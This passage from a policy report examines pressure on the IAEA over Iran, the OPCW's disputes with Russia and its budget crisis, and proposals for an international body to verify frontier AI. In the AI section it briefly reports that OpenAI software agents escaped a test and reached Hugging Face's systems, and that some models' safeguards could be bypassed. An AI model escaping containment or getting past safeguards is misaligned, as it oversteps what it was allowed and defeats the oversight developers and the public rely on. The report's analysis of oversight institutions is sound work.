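The Board's resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026 do not mention the air strikes. The November resolution notes that the IAEA had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than five months, but does not state what had interrupted the inspections. Baghaei criticized the September 2026 text for the same omission.

This omission is the best evidence for Iran's charge of selectivity. In 1981 the Board condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor within days. The General Conference later declared that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Iran's plants were under safeguards, as Osirak had been. The finding of non-compliance justified pressing Iran for answers, but it didn't justify ignoring the bombing of those plants.

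In September 2025 Iran, China, Russia and several other states proposed a General Conference resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities, but Iran withdrew the draft before a vote. Diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States lobbied against it and raised the possibility of cutting funding to the agency if it moved to restrict Israel's rights. Washington had made the same threat in 1982. Iran said it withdrew the text out of goodwill, so the funding threat may not have been decisive.

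Russia and China argue that resolutions against Iran are also counterproductive. Iran disconnected some of the agency's cameras hours before the June 2022 vote. In September 2025 it agreed with Grossi on a way to restart cooperation, but it said it would suspend the arrangement when UN sanctions returned later that month (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). It cancelled the arrangement after the Board's November resolution (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). But Iran also didn't resolve the questions about the uranium in 2021 or 2023, when the Board adopted no resolutions on Iran.

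### Why the Security Council is likely to do little

The four sponsors, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, said that the September 2026 resolution served "one narrow purpose", fulfilling the Board's duty to report non-compliance. Their joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists the meetings at which the Board had put off that duty: June, September and November 2025, and March and June 2026. The Board did have a duty to report, but it had no deadline, so the majority could wait nearly 15 months after the finding and choose a moment that suited it. The Board had also delayed its report after the 2005 finding, but by only four months.

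| | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the report | 27 to 3, 5 abstaining | 23 to 3, 8 abstaining |
| Russia and China | In favour | Against |
| UN sanctions on Iran | None yet | Reimposed in September 2025; Russia and China dispute this |
| Inspectors | Working at Iran's declared plants | Shut out of the bombed plants |
| Iran and the United States | Not at war | At war since February |

The positions of Russia and China matter most because both hold vetoes. In 2006 they supported the report, and between 2006 and 2010 they voted for all six Security Council resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. In 2026 they said the referral had no legal basis.

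The Council also has fewer new sanctions left to threaten Iran with. The 2015 deal suspended the earlier sanctions, but France, Germany and Britain used a procedure in the deal to restore them on 28 September 2025. Russia, China and Iran consider that step invalid and say the resolution endorsing the deal expired three weeks later. The Council's members therefore disagree about which sanctions are in force, which makes agreement on new ones even less likely.

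Russia and China can't easily use the Security Council to get what Iran wants, either. In their November statement with Iran, they said inspections could fully resume only if attacks and threats ended and there were credible assurances that neither would recur. The United States would probably veto a resolution imposing those terms. The four sponsors told the Board in November that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. That may be true, but it doesn't address Iran's concern that the sites could be bombed again.

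The referral won't give the Council much new information, because the Director General had already been sending it his reports under the November 2025 resolution. In its statement to the Board, published by the EEAS, the European Union called the referral the completion of "a procedural step", and it will probably achieve no more than that while the war continues.

### Grossi's campaign

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN secretary-general in November 2025, and he kept leading the IAEA while he campaigned. This created a conflict of interest, because the permanent members of the Security Council, any of which could block his candidacy, were on opposite sides of the Iranian dispute. Argentina also co-sponsored the September 2026 referral.

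Grossi's campaign for UN Secretary-General is unlikely to have shaped the finding about undeclared uranium. The investigation began before he became Director General in December 2019, and the secretariat completed its assessment six months before his nomination for the UN post. But he may have been thinking about that post before he was nominated, so the timing can't rule out an influence.

The wording of his reports on access became slightly sharper after the nomination, but the period without verification had also grown from five months to nearly a year. In November 2025, shortly before the nomination, he called Iran's unverified uranium "a matter of serious concern" and a matter of compliance with its safeguards agreement. In mid-2026 he called the lack of access "a matter of proliferation concern" and, again, a matter of compliance.

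Grossi also made statements that helped Iran. Mehr News' *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"* reported that Iran's mission in Vienna quoted him as acknowledging that the attacks had created unprecedented circumstances and that Iran's security concerns deserved consideration. He might have said this as a candidate seeking votes from both sides or as an official trying to get his inspectors back in. None of this shows that he altered a technical finding.

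Rafael Grossi's campaign for UN secretary-general was going badly by the end of November 2026. In the Security Council's ninth informal poll, three permanent members opposed him, one more than in the eighth, according to the Argentine news site Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi, segundo en carrera por secretario general de la ONU*. Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026) also reported three opposed. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he came fourth, with seven votes for him and eight against, and three permanent members still opposed him. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto, according to Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi avanza en su candidatura a la ONU tras votación* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes, but two permanent members opposed her, so the contest remained undecided.

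Leaked totals from the secret ballots show that three permanent members opposed Grossi. Even if China and Russia were two of them, at least one of the United States, Britain and France must have opposed him as well. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had traded his agency's findings for Western support.

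## Lost seats and unpaid dues at the OPCW, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, a majority of OPCW members has repeatedly kept Russia from winning a seat on the Executive Council, although Russia can veto a candidate for UN secretary-general. In 2026 the OPCW also ran short of money, mainly because the United States had not paid most of its dues.

### Four lost elections

Eastern Europe has five of the Council's 41 seats, and members vote on three of them one year and two the next. In 2023 Russia received 65 votes, one short of the 66 it needed, according to TASS (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia excluded from key Chemical Weapons Council for second year in row* notes that Russia had never lost a Council election before. It has received fewer votes every year since.

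| Election | Winners | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| 2024 | Czech Republic (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| 2025 | Ukraine, Slovakia, Slovenia | 51 |
| 24 November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

In 2024, Russia had the support of 40 percent of the 140 states that voted. In 2026, the three candidates received 274 votes in total. If each state could vote for two candidates, at least 137 states voted and at most about a third of them supported Russia.

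Ukraine regards Russia's election defeats as accountability. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said after the 2026 vote that a state using banned chemicals as weapons "cannot oversee" the convention's implementation, Interfax-Ukraine reported. But the first defeat came a year before the OPCW published any laboratory result from Ukraine, and no governing body has found Russia in non-compliance. Syria lost its right to stand for election only after the attribution team's reports and a two-thirds vote, while Russia lost its seat without either. Still, no state is entitled to win an election, and governments may take an invasion into account when they vote.

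Russia's foreign ministry called the 2023 vote an "electoral execution", and Russian senator Grigory Karasin said that Russia's opponents wanted to push it out of the organization, according to Gazeta.Ru (2023). Russia also has a strong claim to a seat under Article VIII of the treaty, which says that one of the five Eastern European seats should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. But the rule allows exceptions and lets the regional group consider other factors.

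A more practical worry is that Russia will lose interest in a body it can't help govern. It once declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than any other member, and inspectors need its cooperation. So far Russia has stayed, and it still votes in the Conference. Inspectors visited a converted weapons plant in Russia during the winter of 2025–26, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The clearest change is that unanimity in the Council is easier to reach, and less informative, now that Russia has no vote there. This applies to the unanimous support for a revised budget that Britain praised in November 2026.

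### Identifying the gas but not the user

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS, a tear gas, but bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using it to force Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches.

The first case the OPCW examined took place near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Ukraine gave a visiting OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench, and two designated laboratories found CS in them, according to Defence Blog's *OPCW confirms use of banned gas in Ukraine*. A second visit covered three incidents from October 2024 (OPCW (2025)), and a third report followed in June 2025. The teams concluded that Ukraine had kept the chain of custody intact.

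None of the three reports identifies who was responsible. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), Arias explained that Ukraine had asked only for help identifying chemicals. Establishing what had happened, or who had done it, would require a different kind of investigation on a different legal basis. The laboratories couldn't have answered those questions anyway, because many states keep CS for their police and the OPCW does not routinely inspect these stocks.

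Ukrainian investigators had collected all the samples. An intact chain of custody shows that nobody tampered with a sample after the investigators collected it, but it can't show how the CS got into the trench.

Russia's mission objected that technical assistance did not include interviewing witnesses or receiving photographs and video, TASS reported. That objection is weak because a team checking where a sample came from has to question the people who collected it. According to Vesti (2026), Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, questioned the experts' honesty in September 2026 and pointed out that the secretariat had still not named a culprit. Yet he also maintains that the secretariat has no right to name one.

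In July 2025 Russia also asked for technical assistance, alleging an intention to use chemical weapons in Ukraine. The secretariat sent questions on 21 July, and Russia took eight weeks to answer. The secretariat replied about a month later with more questions and with changes to a draft agreement protecting its staff. The two sides were still discussing the terms in March 2026. By then Ukraine had received three reports and Russia none, but neither the delay nor the questions show that the secretariat treated Russia unfairly.

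### Ukraine's national report

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka incident. OPCW experts assisted, as the 2018 decision on attribution allows. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, the report concludes that Russian soldiers carried out the attack, and that a state-owned Russian factory made the grenade and sent it to the front through a military arsenal.

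The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, which is not the same as endorsing the conclusion. The factory's records or markings may show who made a grenade, but armies capture each other's munitions, so identifying the user takes other evidence, such as drone footage, intercepted orders or prisoners' testimony. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Tarabrin said the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Even if he is right about the post, the laboratories' discovery of CS does not depend on it.

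Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals. The Illinka case is some evidence for that claim but can't confirm the number, since Ukraine chose which cases to show the OPCW. Ukraine also has an interest in the outcome because it competed with Russia for a Council seat. Its foreign ministry said the Illinka grenade and soil samples had been a "crucial argument" for keeping Russia out in 2024.

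An investigation by the OPCW itself would be more credible to governments that distrust both sides. Ukraine could request one under Article X of the convention, which covers riot-control agents used as a method of warfare and obliges the director-general to open an investigation within 24 hours. The visits the OPCW has reported were based on requests for technical assistance instead. An Article X investigation would not by itself create a team to name the perpetrators.

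### What the November Conference did

On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for "the identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW", according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Vivdych counts 35 countries. Britain told the Conference that independent identification by the OPCW was "the necessary next step".

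These were only appeals. Press accounts up to 26 November, the day before the session was due to end, report no vote giving the secretariat this task in Ukraine. Arias reads the 2018 decision as requiring a separate vote for that, with two-thirds of the votes cast in favour. Thirty-four states are also too few to call a special session, which takes 65, but the annual Conference could make the decision without one.

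Russia already objects to the office in the headline of TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility*. In the article, Tarabrin names only the IIT, which dates from the 2018 decision. The newer body is the Office of Special Missions, which Arias created on 1 June 2025. It checks Syria's declaration, establishes whether attacks took place there and identifies the perpetrators. It also coordinates the OPCW's response when any member asks for help over an alleged chemical attack.

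The new office has no mandate to name perpetrators in Ukraine. But it handles both attribution in Syria and requests like Ukraine's, so the OPCW could quickly extend attribution to Ukraine if members approved. Russia therefore has some reason to see the office as preparation for that step. The merger also has a drawback for everyone else, because the separation between confirming an attack and naming the attacker is less convincing when one office does both.

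### A quarter of the budget missing

On 23 November 2026 Dallafior told the Conference that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, remained unpaid. She had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December while they reviewed their plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

In an email to staff three days earlier, she wrote that the OPCW's "largest payer" had not paid its full contribution. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) quotes the email and cites Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, who told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution by October. If it paid nothing more before the Conference, it still owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the missing money, with other members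 owing the rest.

The OPCW had already spent its reserve of €8 million, which would cover about five weeks of normal spending. Late payments had also forced it to draw €3 million from the reserve the year before. In 2025, enough money arrived at the end of October to keep it running until the new year.

The pause covers visits to Syria and other activities that donors partly pay for.

### Pressure or plain non-payment?

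Russia's withholding was plainly meant to influence the OPCW. In December 2023 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Russia and some of its partners would keep withholding the part of their dues that paid for the attribution team. The sum was small. Russia pays roughly 2 percent of the OPCW's budget, so its share of the €2.4 million that Arias requested for the team in 2019 would have been about €50,000. Members have since stressed that states must pay "in full, and without conditions" (OPCW).

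The American case looks different. Washington has made no public demand for a particular decision, as it did over Bustani in 2002, and it has withheld most of its bill, not the cost of one activity. It is also behind with payments to organizations that verify no weapons treaty:

- The United States did not pay its UN dues for 2025, according to Deseret News' *United Nations faces imminent financial crisis* (2026).
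- In March 2025 an American delegate told the World Trade Organization that a suspension of payments to international bodies applied to it too, according to a source quoted in International Business Times' *US 'In Arrears' At The WTO* (2025).
- It owed the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization $90.3 million and €58.3 million in November 2025, about a quarter of it from earlier years, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025).

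General non-payment explains the American arrears better than an attempt to change the OPCW's findings, though it can still be political. A government trying to change those findings would have no reason to stop paying for food statistics, and the United States has no obvious interest in interrupting the destruction of Assad's weapons. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026) that the State Department told the Washington Post it continually assessed whether the OPCW could handle taxpayers' money responsibly. This may be a standard answer, or it may mean that Washington expects something in return for paying.

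Even an explicit demand doesn't show why a member state fell behind on its dues. In February 2026 the United States threatened to leave the International Energy Agency unless the agency stopped modelling a path to net-zero emissions. The United States was two years behind on its dues there (Mathiesen and Munster (2026), in *US two years behind on payments to energy club*), so the debt had probably begun before the threat.

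The government's own instructions and the dates of its payments would be better evidence. A memo tying the money to an OPCW appointment or investigation would show an attempt to steer the organization. A payment that arrived soon after the OPCW dropped a project Washington disliked would be weaker evidence of the same thing. If the United States paid many organizations at once after releasing funds for all of them, pressure on the OPCW in particular would be unlikely.

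Why a state fails to pay makes little difference to the inspectors. Russia and its partners tried to cut the attribution team's funding by vote in 2018 and failed, but American arrears now threaten the same work. The arrears also give the United States influence it may not have sought, because a director-general who can't pay for December's missions has good reason to avoid offending the country that owes the most.

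### What donors choose to fund

Voluntary contributions have filled some of the gaps, but donors decide which ones. Members set aside only €438,498 for the Syria mission in the 2026 budget, about half of one percent of the total. The mission relies mainly on voluntary contributions, and Britain says it has given £3.85 million to the OPCW's Syria fund since Assad fell, more than any other member.

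The OPCW secretariat must spend an earmarked donation on the purpose the donor chose. By March 2026 its fund for assistance to Ukraine had received €8.2 million and spent €3.4 million. The secretariat can't use the remaining €4.8 million to inspect a chemical plant in another country, however short of cash it is. In November 2026 Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 for specific purposes such as Syria and training, so neither gift reduced the general shortfall, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026).

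Earmarked donations can skew the evidence even if no one alters a finding. Such donations paid for 90 chemical detectors for Ukraine and helped train its experts, including 120 who took courses in collecting samples. Ukraine can therefore document attacks on its troops better than a country without such donors. That help is legitimate, since Ukraine asked for it and says it is under attack. But it means the number of well-documented cases against a state depends partly on how many wealthy governments oppose it.

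Money doesn't explain every difference. The secretariat has not opened an investigation into alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but Arias said in March 2026 that he had not received a sufficiently substantiated request and could not act on his own initiative.

Members have asked the secretariat to move core work gradually into the regular budget, and Britain welcomed the money for Syria in the revised 2027 budget. The shift would reduce donors' control over what the OPCW does, but make more of its work depend on compulsory dues. The United States is responsible for about 21 percent of those dues, so the OPCW would have to collect about €210,000 from Washington for every €1 million of Syria costs that members move into the regular budget.

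## Proposals for an international AI verification body, 2023 to 2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to admit OPCW inspectors, but no international body has a similar right to inspect the companies that develop advanced AI. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that could verify compliance with rules on AI. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. That month, news outlets also reported that the White House had asked American companies to keep their newest models from British government testers.

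### Testing by invitation

Several governments have institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best funded. It examines models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A company can therefore refuse to have its models tested.

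The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), neither of which can carry out inspections. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review existing research and report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments.

Even so, the United States objected to both the panel and the Dialogue. In February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The panel cannot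 enter a laboratory or demand data, so the objection was to a UN role in AI, not to intrusive inspections.

China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries in July 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

The idea of an IAEA for AI became prominent in May 2023, when three leaders of the American AI company OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" with authority to inspect the most powerful systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the following month that he would favour such an agency. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an advisory body he had convened, did not yet recommend an agency, but said that one with powers of verification and enforcement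 might become necessary if the risks grew.

In July 2026 OpenAI's software agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* ("frontier" means most advanced). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and urged UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as reported in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

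Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, does not define the thresholds, and does not list the United States, China, Britain or France as signatories. An institution created by the signatories alone could therefore oversee few of the leading developers.

The American absence is easy to explain, since President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The British and French absences are more puzzling, because British Prime Minister Andy Burnham spent the same week promoting common global standards and President Emmanuel Macron called for the capacity to audit AI models. Both governments may have preferred to lead their own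 initiatives.

On 23 September France convened the first Security Council meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at another UN meeting, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The American position therefore predates the Nordic call and the incidents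 that prompted it.

Three days after the Council met, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves governments to negotiate the details later, as the UN climate treaty did. He said that AI might also need an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA, which verifies compliance, and of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). Legislators can't commit their governments, but 58 of them, from 36 countries, had signed a declaration by 23 November asking the General Assembly to start negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

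The United States and China also reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents in late September. Axios reported that they would hold a dialogue on "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers. The agreement includes the two countries that matter most, but it provides for talks and exchanging warnings, not inspections.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026, meant to build support for the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue's new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also seek "common understandings on priority areas" before a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). None of these meetings is a treaty negotiation. After the first Dialogue, its co-chairs reported that governments still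 disagreed about what form institutions should take.

### Two detailed drafts

Researchers have gone further than governments in describing how a verification body might work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency with a dual mandate like the IAEA's. The agency would help countries share the benefits of AI and check that they followed safety rules. National governments would regulate their own companies, and the agency would monitor whether they did so adequately.

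Belfield proposes building the agency in stages. National testing institutes, mostly in countries allied with the United States, would first evaluate models together. Governments would then agree on safeguards, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance. Audits and inspections of data centres would come last, as a trial.

The proposal pairs the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join. It would also make a decision against a country far more damaging than an IAEA finding of non-compliance, which leads to a report that the Security Council can ignore. Governments would therefore have more reason to lobby the agency, and the countries that make the chips would have the most influence.

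Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most powerful models in a joint project. The country leading the largest project the agency inspects would then also be one of the agency's most important members.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something more drastic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival, and they want to stop its development until it can be done safely. Their limits depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations:

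- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train models freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.

The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computation, and several governments have applied extra scrutiny only from 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

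An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The United States and China would be the Council's only members at first, though they could admit others. Neither could outvote the other, so each would in effect have a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where the power lies, and that the agreement could adapt faster if fewer governments were needed to change the rules.

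Under the draft, the United States and China would also keep checking on each other. Intelligence agencies would help find hidden chips, and each country could confirm for itself that the other was complying. In this respect the draft is closer to the test-ban system, where governments judge the evidence for themselves, than to the IAEA.

| Proposal | Members | Who leads or decides | Access | Penalties |
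|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency, 2024 | Allied countries first, others later | Grows out of cooperation among allied testing institutes | Model evaluations, then trial audits and inspections of data centres | No imports of advanced AI chips |
| Superintelligence agreement, 2025 | As many countries as possible | Council of the United States and China, each able to block the other | Physical access to chips, interviews, national intelligence | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of banned projects |
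| Nordic-led call, 2026 | UN members | Left to negotiation | "Verification", not yet defined | Left to negotiation |
| Singapore's convention, 2026 | UN members | A meaningful role for every state | Some of the IAEA's verification functions | Undecided |

The diplomatic proposals could include the most states but are the least detailed. Governments that took up the Nordic call would still have to decide who appoints the institution's head, who funds the institution and how its members vote. The OPCW's provisions on these matters were decisive in Bustani's dismissal and in the organization's shortage of money.

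### How Washington kept models from British testers

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior American official and one other person, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

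The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with allies, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

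The policy was not applied very consistently. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, though American officials may have finished their own review by then. But Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. It cites a letter to Parliament from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who said that no organization outside the United States had access. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to foreign partners, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The request may therefore have been in force weeks before Politico revealed it.

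The administration had used a stronger measure in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a report that the models' safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports.

The Daily Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request about the British testers, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models and named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement is good evidence that the institute had access to new American models, but Google was not one of the two companies in the original report.

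LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. The restriction lasted about two and a half weeks after it became public, or about six weeks in all if it was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

The stated reason is plausible, because some of these models can break into computer systems and a government might reasonably want to fix its own vulnerabilities before more people have access to the models. British officials suspected a broader protectionist shift, according to a Financial Times report that ITPro cites. No evidence has emerged that Washington wanted to influence the institute's conclusions.

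Whatever the motive, the developers' home government could decide when a foreign evaluator saw their models. It had more control than the governments that supplied the IAEA with intelligence, because IAEA inspectors could also take their own samples, while the British testers can't examine a model they don't have. Asked whether the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

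A treaty could make such a refusal unlawful. It might not end the refusal, as the IAEA has found in Iran.

### Is AI enough like uranium?

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, replied to the idea in 2023 with *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. A basic difficulty with the nuclear model is that IAEA inspectors account for physical material, such as plutonium, which they can weigh, seal in a container and check again later. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy.

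Belfield answers that the chips and data centres needed to train frontier models are as physical as a reactor. He estimates that by 2030 a single training run might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. He also finds the AI chip supply chain easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

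Counting chips in data centres is a good way to verify how models are trained, but not what happens to them afterwards. Inspectors who monitored every large data centre could still miss a stolen copy of a model. They might also miss the sort of danger that appeared in 2026, when the harm depended partly on the tools and network access that developers had given their agents.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure that follows from physics. But the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as methods improve. If it halved every year, for example, a model trained at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could in five years match one that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That is more than the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP Belfield gives for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023.

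Scher and colleagues accept this problem and offer two remedies: members could lower the limits, and they would ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The ban goes well beyond the nuclear precedent, because the IAEA asks many countries to declare nuclear research but doesn't prohibit it. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

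An AI verification body would also differ from the IAEA in which countries it mainly inspects. The IAEA does most of its safeguards work in countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept inspections, though all five have volunteered some facilities. An AI body would have to concentrate on the United States and China, as if the IAEA had started in 1957 by inspecting the United States and the Soviet Union.

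The OPCW is a closer precedent on this point, since its inspectors watched both the United States and Russia destroy their chemical weapons. But both countries had already agreed to give up those weapons, while neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI.

Supporters of an AI agency also disagree about its purpose. Balakrishnan wants safeguards but thinks it is "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports. Scher and colleagues think only a halt would be safe. Inspectors would need different rules for each goal, because enforcing safeguards means checking that companies test powerful models properly, while enforcing a halt means checking that nobody trains such models.

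Either plan could take too long to carry out. Belfield points out that the nuclear system took decades to build, and expects that AI institutions might too. The IAEA's members did not approve wider inspections, designed to find undeclared plants like Iraq's, until 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded. Scher and colleagues warn that a long delay could make AI impossible to verify, because chips may spread and the supply chain may become less concentrated.

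## How an AI verification body could resist powerful members

An AI verification body would be open to the same five kinds of pressure as the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO, because its members would also control its mandate, leadership, money, information and votes. Rules can make each of these harder to abuse, but every rule has drawbacks, and a determined great power can evade most of them. Existing treaties and researchers' drafts contain some useful rules. Those given here without a source are inferred from the disputes at the three bodies.

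### A mandate that can keep up with AI

OPCW members fought over attribution because their treaty did not clearly say whether the secretariat had that power. An AI treaty could state from the start that the secretariat may name the company or government behind a violation. It could also set a standard of proof, give the accused a right of reply and provide a way to correct mistakes, none of which the OPCW's 2018 decision did.

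A detailed mandate soon goes out of date in such a fast-changing field. Scher and colleagues would let the director-general immediately change the limits on computation, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, if waiting would create a security risk. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Since approval would require the agreement of both the United States and China, either could end a change it disliked by doing nothing. The director-general would have more power if changes stayed in force until the Council voted to reverse them, but then an unelected official could impose lasting limits on a large industry.

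A great power has its best chance to weaken the verification body's mandate before it signs the treaty. It could refuse to join unless the treaty exempted military data centres, and then move its most sensitive work into them. Other governments could prevent this only by rejecting the exemption, at the risk that the country would stay out.

### Removing the head

The tribunal that ruled for Bustani accepted that members might dismiss a head for grave misconduct once an independent body had heard his defence. An AI treaty could set out a procedure in which members state the charge, a panel of judges rules within, say, 90 days, and nobody can appoint a successor before the ruling. The ban matters because Bustani's successor took over long before Bustani won his case. The drawback is that a bad director-general would keep the job for up to three more months.

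The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Council recall the director-general without stated grounds or a hearing. Neither the United States nor China could do this alone, but a director-general who caught both breaking the rules would have no protection.

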